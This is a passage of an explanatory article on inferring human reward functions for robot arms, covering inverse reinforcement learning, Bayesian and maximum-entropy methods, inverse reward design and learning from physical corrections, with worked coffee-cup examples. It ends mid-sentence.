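# Inferring a person's reward function for robot manipulation and checking by visualisation what was learned

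## Reward functions in robot manipulation and why they have to be inferred

A robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a desk can take many paths past the laptop and the person sitting there. A reward function is a rule that scores each motion by how good it is, and the robot picks a motion with a high score. Engineers can write this rule by hand, or the robot can infer it from a person's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL assumes that the person is acting to achieve a high score under the rule. At first, the robot learned from demonstrations of the whole task. Researchers have since added pushes on the moving arm, answers about which of two motions is better, and plain language. With any of these inputs, the result is a set of numbers, and the person needs a way to check whether those numbers match what they wanted.

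The cup scene recurs across this research. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), an arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table with a person sitting nearby. In *CRED* (2026), an arm delivers coffee across a table cluttered with a laptop, a phone, glasses and a piggy bank. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a seven-jointed arm that carries a cup past a laptop and a person. Most of the details below come from that version.

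### States, features and weights

A state describes the scene at one instant. In the simulation by Merker and colleagues, it consists of 109 numbers, which cover the angles of the arm's joints and the positions and orientations of joints and objects. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one motion, and here it has 21 states. People don't have preferences about 109 separate numbers, so the robot reduces each state to a few features, which are measurable aspects of the motion that a person may care about. This scene has four features: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance from the hand to the person, the hand's height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

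The usual reward function is a weighted sum of the features:

R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory, φ(τ) is the vector of its feature values, each summed over all its states, and θ is the vector of reward weights, which set how much each feature counts and in which direction. A positive weight on distance to the laptop rewards keeping away from it, a negative weight rewards coming close, and a zero weight makes the distance irrelevant. This linear form is old but still in use. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), for example, treats a user's preferences as a vector of such weights and the user's preferred motion as the one with the highest weighted sum of features.

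An invented example with only two features shows what the weights do. The features are clearance from the laptop and clearance from the person, each scaled from 0 to 1 over a whole motion. Motion A stays far from the laptop but passes close to the person, and motion B does roughly the reverse. One user worries mostly about the laptop, and another worries mostly about being bumped.

| Motion | Laptop clearance | Person clearance | Reward with weights (0.8, 0.2) | Reward with weights (0.2, 0.8) |
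|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Motion A scores higher under the first user's weights and motion B scores higher under the second user's, although the motions and the measurements are the same. With any single set of weights, the robot will therefore move the cup the wrong way for one of them.

### What goes wrong when an engineer fixes the weights

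Losey and colleagues wrote that "[d]ifferent end-users have different objectives", and that one person's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) found some direct evidence of differences between people in *Context Matters*, when they asked twelve people how the sharpness of a utensil should affect the distance a robot keeps from a person. Six shared one general preference, and the other six described five different variations on it. On distance to a hot stove, seven agreed and the other five each had a different preference. The sample is small, and the questions were about how a feature should matter as circumstances change, which is more detailed than giving it a single weight. Still, a robot built around the most common answer would have suited only about half of the participants. The number of possible preferences also grows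 quickly with the number of features. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used a mug-delivery task with five features, each of which could attract, repel or not matter. Even this crude scheme allows 242 distinct preferences (three options for each of five features, less the case where nothing matters).

Setting the weights is hard even when the engineer knows whose preferences the reward should match. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune eight reward weights to match an expert's preferences in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. The five who worked without a score showing how well they were doing adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the target pad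 in 20% of runs. The sample is very small and the task doesn't involve a robot arm, but the participants were specialists who had a written description of every feature.

Omitted features cause a different kind of failure. A feature missing from the sum effectively has a weight of zero, so the robot will trade any amount of it for a small gain elsewhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) illustrated this with a designer who teaches a mobile robot to prefer dirt paths to grass but never thinks of lava. When lava lies between the robot and its target, the robot drives straight through it because its reward includes no penalty for lava. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) described a household example in which a person wants cups carried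 low over the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. Inferring the weights does not solve this problem by itself, since a robot cannot learn a weight for a feature it does not measure. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) called it unrealistic to specify beforehand every feature that may matter to a person.

Experiments in this field often compare a learning robot with a fixed baseline, a robot whose reward weights are set in advance and do not change with the person's feedback. Losey and colleagues used impedance control, the most common way for an arm to respond to touch, as their baseline. The arm gives way like a spring when the person pushes it and returns to its original path when the person lets go. If it is carrying a cup too high, the person has to push it down again and again. Beating such a baseline shows that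 learning from the push helps, but gives little evidence about whether one way of learning is better than another.

An alternative to inferring a reward function is to have the robot copy the person's actions. Bobu and colleagues compare the two approaches. Imitation needs no model of the person, but it reproduces the person's mistakes along with their skill and copes badly when conditions change. A reward function is meant to capture why a motion is good, so it can still rank motions when the laptop has moved. Learning one requires an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their goals, and usually a good deal of data.

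### Many rewards fit one demonstration

Suppose the person guides the arm along motion A when B was also possible. In the two-feature example, the difference in reward between A and B is 0.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₂, so the demonstration shows only that the weight on the laptop is greater than the weight on the person. The weights (0.8, 0.2) satisfy that condition, but so do (1, 0), which describe someone indifferent to being bumped, and (0.5, −0.5), which describe someone who wants the cup brought close. Hwang and colleagues described the same difficulty in a real scene, where one demonstration could mean "stay near the human", "avoid the laptop", both, or a preference for curved paths.

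Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward in the table by ten still leaves A ahead of B for the first user, 7.8 to 4.8, and adding five to each original reward leaves A ahead, 5.78 to 5.48. Neither change affects which motion is best, so neither can be detected from a record of best motions. If the constant is added to each state instead of each motion, the motions must all have the same number of states, as the 21-state trajectories do, because otherwise a bonus per state favours longer motions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in the inference itself, shifting the features by a constant does not change the robot's conclusions about the weights.

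In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how ambiguous the reward remains given several kinds of data, and showed that some ambiguity remains even with infinite data. Besides rescaling, they considered potential shaping, which gives every state an arbitrary score and adds the change in score to the reward at each step. If later rewards are not discounted, these additions sum to the difference between the final and initial scores, so all motions from the same start to the same goal gain the same amount. They consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use, since the robot can then use any of them.

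That condition fails easily once the scene changes. Suppose the person moves a lamp and a third motion C becomes possible, with clearances of 0.6 from the laptop and 0.7 from the person. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) still favour A, by 0.78 to 0.62. Weights of (0.55, 0.45) also explain the original demonstration, but they now favour C, by 0.645 to 0.63. Two robots with these different weights would have behaved identically before the lamp moved, but would now choose different motions. Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger result, that a learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the robot's actions. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, so it does not carry over directly to the linear rewards used here, though the lamp example shows that these have a similar problem.

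Demonstrations can also be ambiguous because people have limited attention. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or they may care a great deal but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues point out that the demonstrations alone are not enough to tell which is true.

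### A model of imperfect choice

The argument so far treats the person as always showing the best motion. Nobody guiding a seven-jointed arm by hand manages that, and a robot that took every wobble as deliberate would learn nonsense. The standard remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that people choose better motions exponentially more often, with some noise:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

Dividing this by the sum of the same expression over all the motions the person could have chosen gives a probability. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person's behaviour follows the reward. The person acts at random at β = 0 and becomes a perfect optimiser as β grows without limit. For the first user choosing between A and B, whose rewards differ by 0.30, the model predicts A half the time at β = 0, 57% of the time at β = 1, and 95% of the time at β = 10.

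The robot can also use the same formula in reverse to work out how much to learn from a demonstration. At β = 10, a demonstration of A is about twenty times as probable under the weights (0.8, 0.2) as under (0.2, 0.8), which is strong evidence for the first set. At β = 1 the ratio is only about 1.35, so the robot should barely change its estimate of the weights. A single β for all features may be too coarse, and some recent work gives each feature its own.

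A perfectly consistent person's choices reveal only which motion they prefer, but how often a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse motion also reveals how much better the other one is in reward. If they choose the better motion 95% of the time at β = 10, the gap is about 0.30. Skalse and colleagues showed that this makes noisy comparisons less ambiguous than noiseless ones, given unlimited data and people who err exactly as the formula says. The robot also has to know β, because doubling all the weights and halving β predicts identical behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a method built on the Boltzmann-rational model cannot distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour under that model.

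The Boltzmann model does not describe people's errors exactly. It descends from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for choices among a few distinct options, whereas an arm's possible motions form a continuum full of near-duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the effect of near-duplicates by showing online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and equally short paths round it to the left and right. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, nearly the same as the first. The model predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, because each added path takes a share of the probability, but 41% went left. The model's predictions for an arm therefore depend heavily on which alternative motions the person is assumed to have considered. It remains the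 default because it is simple and works well enough, and most results in this field rest on it.

The second common point of comparison is a Bayesian baseline without the new method being tested. It keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the reward weights that shifts towards weights under which the person's feedback was likely. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives a clear example, called "Standard". It starts by treating all weight vectors up to length 1 as equally likely and updates on ten demonstrations. It then shows the person pairs of motions, choosing each pair for its information gain, the amount by which one answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. This baseline is much harder to beat than a fixed one because it already learns from everything the person does.

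### Scoring a learned reward against the true one

In simulation, the experimenter chooses the true weights, generates a simulated person's behaviour from them, and checks what the robot recovers. *CRED*, for instance, uses ten simulated users, each with different true weights. Comparing the learned weights directly with the true ones would be misleading because rescaled weights are equally good, so researchers mostly compare their consequences, commonly using three measures.

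- **Regret** is the true reward of the best available motion minus the true reward of the motion that the learned reward selects. Zero is perfect.
- **Normalised reward** is the true reward of the motions that the learned reward selects, scaled by the range of true rewards available. Merker and colleagues average over the twenty test motions that the learned reward ranks highest.
- **Pairwise win rate** is the share of pairs of motions in which the learned reward and the true reward prefer the same one.

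Regret, normalised reward and win rate can give quite different impressions of the same learned reward. Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.2), the robot learns (0.55, 0.45), and it can choose between motions A, B and C. It picks C, for a regret of 0.78 − 0.62 = 0.16. Its normalised reward is 0.47, on a scale where the worst motion scores 0 and the best scores 1. But it orders two of the three pairs correctly, a win rate of 67%. The win rate includes how well the robot ranks motions it would never carry out, while the other two measures score only the motion it ranks first.

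A good score can also be due to luck. When the simulated teachers of Merker and colleagues ignored height above the table, normalised reward was still high from the start, because motions that did well on the other three features could happen to stay low as well. The simulated teachers in that study are also Boltzmann-rational by construction, so the robot's assumption about people is broadly true of them but not of real people.

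All three measures require the true reward, which is unknown for a real user. Users cannot supply it because people do not think of their preferences as numerical weights. In their study with a physical arm, Merker and colleagues therefore assigned the twelve participants a goal, which was to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. They did the same in *Asking Smarter Questions*. This makes normalised reward computable, but it then measures how well people can convey an assigned goal. Even that measurement is imperfect because, as Bobu and colleagues noted, participants who are given criteria may also care about others.

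Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let people teach their own preferences, so there was no true reward to score against. Instead, they showed each participant four unlabelled versions on a screen of what the robot might have learned, and asked the participant to examine, rate and rank them. The result depends on whether people can recognise their own preferences in a picture of what the robot has learned.

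## 2000–2018: from demonstrations and hand-written rewards to a probability over rewards

Early work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looked for one reward function that would explain a demonstration. Between 2000 and 2018, researchers replaced this single function with a probability distribution over all the rewards that might explain the demonstration. They then inferred the same kind of distribution from rewards that engineers write by hand.

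### Looking for a single reward

Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first machine-learning algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, so a reward function explains it only if no other behaviour would have scored higher. For a linear reward and a demonstrated motion τ_D, this means that

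θ·φ(τ_D) ≥ θ·φ(τ) for every other possible motion τ.

Setting every weight to zero satisfies the condition, because all motions then score zero and the demonstration ties for best. Many less trivial weights do too. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. It affected all three of their algorithms. Two of them need to know what the demonstrator would do in every state, while the third needs only observed trajectories.

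Their remedy was to choose the reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour beat its alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. The two-feature cup example shows a weakness of this rule. The user chose motion A, with clearances of 0.9 from the laptop and 0.3 from the person at the desk, over motion B, with clearances of 0.4 and 0.8. A's reward exceeds B's by 0.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₂. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, this margin is widest at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1. A robot with these weights would keep the cup away from the laptop and steer it towards the person. The user may not have wanted this, but a method that returns a single reward doesn't show that the −1 is a guess.

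### Matching behaviour without recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the more modest aim of making a robot perform as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true reward is. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expected reward of a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) is then the same weighted sum of the policy's average feature totals. Two policies with the same average totals therefore earn the same expected reward under any weights. If the totals are within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

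Their algorithm uses this fact in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and measure its average feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The output is a collection of policies, at least one of which performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true reward. The algorithm does not identify which one, so Abbeel and Ng suggested that a designer look through the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the robot can choose among them at random, in proportions that reproduce the demonstrator's feature totals. Neither option requires the demonstrator to be optimal.

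They tested the method in a highway-driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was careful, and another consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of the loop they picked a policy by inspection, and it reproduced the demonstrated style every time. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one, as expected. But the careful driver also preferred the middle lane to the left lane, and the weights on those lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The theory guarantees good behaviour but not accurate weights, so watching the car drive is a better check on what it learned than reading its weights.

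### A probability for every motion

Matching feature totals leaves open how to match them. If the user shows motions A and B equally often, the average clearances are 0.65 and 0.55. A robot that alternates between A and B matches these averages, but so does one that always takes a single motion with clearances of 0.65 and 0.55. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over motions that match the averages, they used the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has the form

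P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(τ))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β absorbed into the weights. The model therefore has a second justification, independent of its origins in psychology: it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the demonstrations.

The robot learns the weights by adjusting them until the motions it predicts have the same average features as the demonstrations. Suppose the user shows A three times and B once, so the average clearance is 0.775 from the laptop and 0.425 from the person. With both weights at zero, the model gives A and B equal probability and predicts averages of 0.65 and 0.55. The laptop clearance is too low and the person clearance too high, so the robot raises θ₁ and lowers θ₂ by the same amount. It repeats this until the model predicts A 75% of the time, which happens at about (1.1, −1.1). The prediction depends only on the difference between the weights,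 which is about 2.2, so (2.2, 0) and (3.2, 1) fit just as well.

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes Boltzmann-rational choices and returns one set of weights and a probability for every motion. The probabilities describe what the person is likely to do given the weights, not how confident the robot should be in the weights.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They gave the model the start and destination of 7,403 trips not used in training. Its most likely route matched 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 77.7% for an older model that predicts one turn at a time, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, and 72.4% for assuming drivers take the fastest route. The gain over the turn-by-turn model was small on this measure, but the new method typically gave the routes drivers took nearly three times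 as high a probability.

The 2008 formula is only approximate when actions have random outcomes. Ziebart later developed maximum causal entropy IRL, which handles this randomness properly. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

For a robot arm, the sum that turns the formula into a probability is hard to compute because it has to cover a continuum of possible motions. In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015) replaced the continuum with a graph of 210,000 arm poses. They learned the weights from paths through this graph, then used them to refine a coarse path into a smooth motion. In one task, the arm had to carry a cup of water upright without passing over a laptop or other electronics. Four users guided the arm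 by hand, giving about 50 demonstrations per task. The reward had roughly 100 features.

In scenes held back from training, the best version had the cup above electronics for 1.2% of the points along its path, compared with 2.1% for the human demonstrations and 17.3% for a standard motion planner. The robot's hand tilted by 5.3 degrees on average, compared with 7.4 for people and 18.2 for the planner. The planner was a fixed baseline given only smoothness and obstacle avoidance. A more informative comparison started the refinement from random paths instead of paths from the graph, and the cup was then above electronics for 3.1% of the path. This is still far below the planner's figure, which suggests that the learned weights account for most of the improvement over the planner. However, the demonstrators all followed the same task description. Pooling demonstrations from four people with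 different preferences would have produced a compromise that might suit none of them.

### A probability for every reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir had already proposed a way to represent uncertainty about the reward. To show why a single reward function is not enough, they described an agent that keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three places. The agent could be seeking a reward in any of the three, and watching it for longer would not reveal which.

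The method starts from a prior, a probability for each possible reward before the robot has seen any behaviour. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if that reward were the true one. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the posterior, the probability of each reward given the observed behaviour.

One update can be done by hand. Suppose the weight w on laptop distance is 0, 1 or 2, with equal prior probability. The user compares two motions that differ only in this feature, by 1, and picks the one with the higher value. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + exp(−w)).

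| Weight w | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 0.70, and dividing each by that total gives the last column, which sums to 1 apart from rounding. The choice is weak evidence, since it raises the average weight only from 1 to 1.18 and leaves a 24% chance that the user does not care about the laptop at all. Four more choices of the same kind would cut that chance to 4% and raise the probability of w = 2 to 69%. If the second choice went the other way instead, the posterior would be about 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19, and indifference would become the most likely explanation.

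Ramachandran and Amir's own likelihood applies to single actions instead of whole motions. The probability of an action grows exponentially with the total reward the person could still collect after taking it. They assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward and follows the same policy throughout, so each action counts as separate evidence. The person may make mistakes and does not need to show the robot what they would do in every state.

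The prior can express knowledge about the task, such as that most states probably don't matter, in which case it is concentrated near zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward under one such prior, the Laplace distribution. In that case, the algorithm's rule for breaking ties between rewards is equivalent to an assumption about which rewards are likely.

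A model that assigns probabilities to single actions can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first step. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a third. A Bayesian method can avoid the problem by using the maximum-entropy formula as its likelihood.

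### Sampling when there are too many rewards to list

Three candidate weights fit in a table, but four features with 21 possible weights each give 194,481 combinations, and ten such features give about 17 trillion. If weights can take any value in a range, no list can be complete. The robot therefore draws a sample of weights from the posterior, usually by a random walk known as Markov chain Monte Carlo.

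In the three-weight example, the robot starts at some weight, say 2, and proposes a neighbouring one, say 1. It compares the products of prior and likelihood at the two weights. If the new product is larger, the robot moves. If it is smaller, the robot moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old, here 0.73/0.88 or 83%, and otherwise stays and counts the old weight again. Over a long run, the walk spends about 24% of its steps at 0, 35% at 1 and 42% at 2. The robot never has to calculate the total over all weights, because that total cancels out of every ratio.

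Most of the computation goes into working out how a person would behave under each proposed reward, which requires solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, keeps the best policy for the current reward and adjusts it when a small change in the reward makes another policy better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes the long-run values of actions and derives the reward from them, which takes much less computation. Its sampler scaled better than PolicyWalk and was the first of this kind to work in continuous state spaces, such as a robot arm's.

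A robot with thousands of sampled rewards still has to choose one motion. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the average of the sampled rewards gives the smallest expected loss. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The simulated demonstrators were deliberately imperfect, which favoured Ramachandran and Amir's method because, unlike Ng and Russell's, it allows for mistakes.

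### Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

Engineers who write a reward by hand also give the robot information about what they want, but only about the scenes they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built inverse reward design on this idea. The robot treats the written weights w̃ as an observation and infers the true weights w from them. It assumes that engineers are more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour in the scenes where they test them:

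P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test scenes)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. To calculate the posterior exactly, the robot would have to consider every reward the engineer could have written and plan a motion for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an approximation. The robot plans its behaviour in the test scenes using the written reward, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by the engineer, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

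In the earlier example of a mobile robot and a lava field, the test scenes contain only grass and dirt. The weight on lava has no effect there, so the written reward provides no evidence about it, and the posterior for that weight stays as wide as the prior.

This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot plans with the average reward. Suppose an engineer tuned a cup-carrying arm on desks without laptops, so the reward for passing over one could be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A short path over the laptop scores 0.9 on everything else, and a detour scores 0.8. The average reward for passing over the laptop is 0, so the robot takes the short path. If it compares worst cases instead, the short path scores −0.1 and the detour still scores 0.8, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of risk-averse planning, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward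 Design* (2023) describes several variants, such as taking the worst case for each state or for the whole trajectory. But a risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are harmless.

In grid-world tests, the robot with inverse reward design went around the lava. When two sensors that had always agreed in the test scenes began to disagree, it went to a target that both recognised. A robot that followed the written reward literally went to cells that only one sensor identified as the target, because the written reward happened to use that sensor. These tests used a hypothetical designer, so they provide little evidence about whether the assumption fits real engineers.

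### Writing a separate reward for each scene

Designers usually adjust one set of reward weights until it works in all their test scenes, and a change that fixes one scene often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets people write a separate reward for each scene and uses Bayesian inference to combine them.

The cup example shows why this could be easier. In one scene, the designer wants motion A instead of B. In another, the designer wants motion D, with clearances of 0.2 from the laptop and 0.9 from the person, instead of motion E, with clearances of 0.7 and 0.3. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) work in the first scene but select E in the second. Weights of (0.2, 0.8) work in the second scene but select B in the first. Weights work in both scenes only if θ₁ is larger than θ₂ but less than 1.2 times as large, as with (0.52,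 0.48). Someone moving sliders could take a long time to find that narrow range, but would easily find weights that work in either scene alone.

Ratner and colleagues treated each written reward as evidence only about its own scene. The robot multiplies the likelihoods from all the scenes to get a posterior. This posterior favours weights that give all the intended motions high scores. In the example, these are weights near (0.52, 0.48), although the designer never wrote them. The second scene also lowers the probability of weights such as (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), which the choice of A over B had not ruled out.

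They tested this with 60 online participants and a simulation of the Jaco, a seven-jointed arm. Each scene had a table, a vase and a person in different positions, and the four features were based on the distance from the robot's hand to the person's head and torso, the vase and the table. Participants saw a target motion generated by hidden true weights. They set their own weights with four sliders, watched the resulting motion, and adjusted the sliders to bring it close to the target. Everyone did this once with a separate reward for each scene and once with a single reward for all scenes.

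Designing the rewards separately significantly reduced both time and regret, and participants found it significantly easier. Across this study and a similar grid-world study with 30 people, time fell by 51.4% on average, ratings for ease of use rose by 84.6%, and regret in new scenes fell by 69.8%. Some of the improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the same kind of inference to the single joint reward. Separate design still had significantly lower regret.

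In further grid-world experiments, designing a reward separately for each scene had the clearest advantage when each scene contained three or four of the five features. When every scene contained all five, each scene was as complicated as the whole problem, and when scenes contained only two, both methods were easy. Separate design saved time with five scenes, but the difference was not significant with three, seven or nine. Participants found scenes harder when few rewards produced the target motion, but those scenes led to lower regret because a correct answer ruled out more alternatives.

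In both main studies, participants had a picture of the right answer to copy. A real designer has to know what a good motion looks like in each scene, and may not notice that a motion is wrong until the robot performs it. The final plan also used the posterior mean, so a feature missing from every scene would cause the same trouble as the laptop in the earlier example. The list of features was also fixed, a limitation that later work tried to remove by having people teach new ones.

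### The person as a partner

In all these methods, the person provides behaviour or a written reward, and the robot interprets it afterwards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also led by Hadfield-Menell, modelled both as players in one game. They receive the same reward, but only the person knows its weights, and the robot starts with a prior over them. The person therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate reward for either.

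In ordinary IRL the person demonstrates the task as well as possible, but in the cooperative game they may do it slightly worse to make their preferences clearer. A user might swing the cup in an unnecessarily wide arc around the laptop, which takes longer now but makes later deliveries better. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of teaching in the solutions to larger games than had been solved before. Earlier methods had to consider a number of possible plans that grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. Their method removes that exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows the reward, and it also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

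A robot that expects to be taught can misread someone who is just doing the task. If the user carries the cup past the laptop in an ordinary curve, the robot may take the lack of a wide arc to mean that they don't care about the laptop. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares this mistake with the opposite one, in which the person is teaching but the robot takes the demonstration at face value. It proves that, in any game where both players share the same payoff, a teaching person paired with a literal robot does better than a literal person paired with a robot that expects teaching. This gives designers who don't know how users will behave a reason to build the literal robot.

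Teaching the robot well may also be too difficult for a person. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a person teaching a complicated robot task optimally has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and that a near-optimal demonstration could be easier to give. The robot can take on some of this work by asking questions. In the cooperative game, a question is another action, worth taking if the answer is likely to improve later motions enough to justify the interruption. Researchers working with robot arms soon adopted a simpler rule, choosing the question with the highest information gain.

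## 2017–2022: learning from physical corrections and chosen comparisons

People give demonstrations and hand-written rewards before the robot starts work, but they often notice a problem only when they watch the arm carry the cup too high or swing it over the laptop. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers developed two ways for a robot to learn at that stage. A person can push the arm while it moves, or the robot can show the person two motions and ask which is better. Both kinds of feedback are evidence about the same reward weights, so a robot can also combine them with demonstrations.

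### A push as evidence

An impedance-controlled arm returns to its old path after a push because its reward never changes. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push an arm because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that the robot's reward is wrong.

Their robot has the right features but starts with the wrong weights. It plans the trajectory τ_R that scores highest under those weights and begins to move. Whenever someone pushes, it goes through four steps:

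1. Estimate the motion the person wanted. The push moves the arm at one point, and the robot spreads that displacement smoothly along the rest of the planned path, keeping the start and the end fixed. The result is a deformed trajectory, τ_H.
2. Calculate the feature totals of τ_H and τ_R.
3. Move the weights in the direction of the difference: θ_new = θ_old + α[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)], where α sets the size of the change.
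4. Plan a new trajectory with the new weights and follow it, still giving way to touch.

Suppose the robot puts a weight of 0 on clearance from the laptop and 0.5 on keeping the cup upright. Its planned path scores 0.3 for clearance and 0.9 for uprightness. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the deformed path scores 0.7 and 0.8. With α = 1, the update adds the differences, +0.4 and −0.1, to the weights, so both become 0.4. The robot then keeps farther from the laptop for the rest of the motion, even after the user lets go. Because the push changed the robot's reward and not just its path, the robot would also keep farther from a second laptop.

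The update rule is an approximation to Bayesian inference. It uses a Boltzmann-rational model in which people prefer trajectories with a high reward but also want to move the arm as little as possible:

P(τ_H | τ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(τ_H) − λ‖τ_H − τ_R‖²)

The last term is the cost of the person's effort. The sum that turns this expression into a probability is again too hard to compute exactly, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximated it near the robot's current plan. With a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights θ₀, the most probable weights after one push are those that maximise

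θ·[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α)

The first part is larger for weights that score the corrected path well above the planned one, and the second part penalises large changes from θ₀. The maximum is at θ₀ + α[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)], which is the rule in step 3. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights.

This calculation is fast enough to run while the arm moves, but it keeps only the most probable weights from the posterior. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) also tracks uncertainty, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate together with its margin of error. Ignoring the uncertainty may only slightly worsen performance. Losey and colleagues compared the fast rule in a simple simulation with a method that keeps a probability for each candidate weight. When the simulated person behaved as the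 model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast rule and 0.55 for the other method.

The robot replans the whole path from start to goal, even when it is halfway through. The arm therefore resists if the new path does not pass through the position the person has just moved it to, and this resistance helps people judge whether they need to push again. If each new plan began from that position, the arm would never resist.

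### How much learning from pushes helps

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten participants, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in a third. The experimenters showed participants the arm's original motion and the desired one, and asked them to correct the arm with as little interaction as possible. Everyone did each task twice with the learning arm and twice with a fixed baseline, an impedance-controlled arm.

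With the learning arm, participants used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing, and the motion was significantly closer to the desired one. They also rated both arms on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

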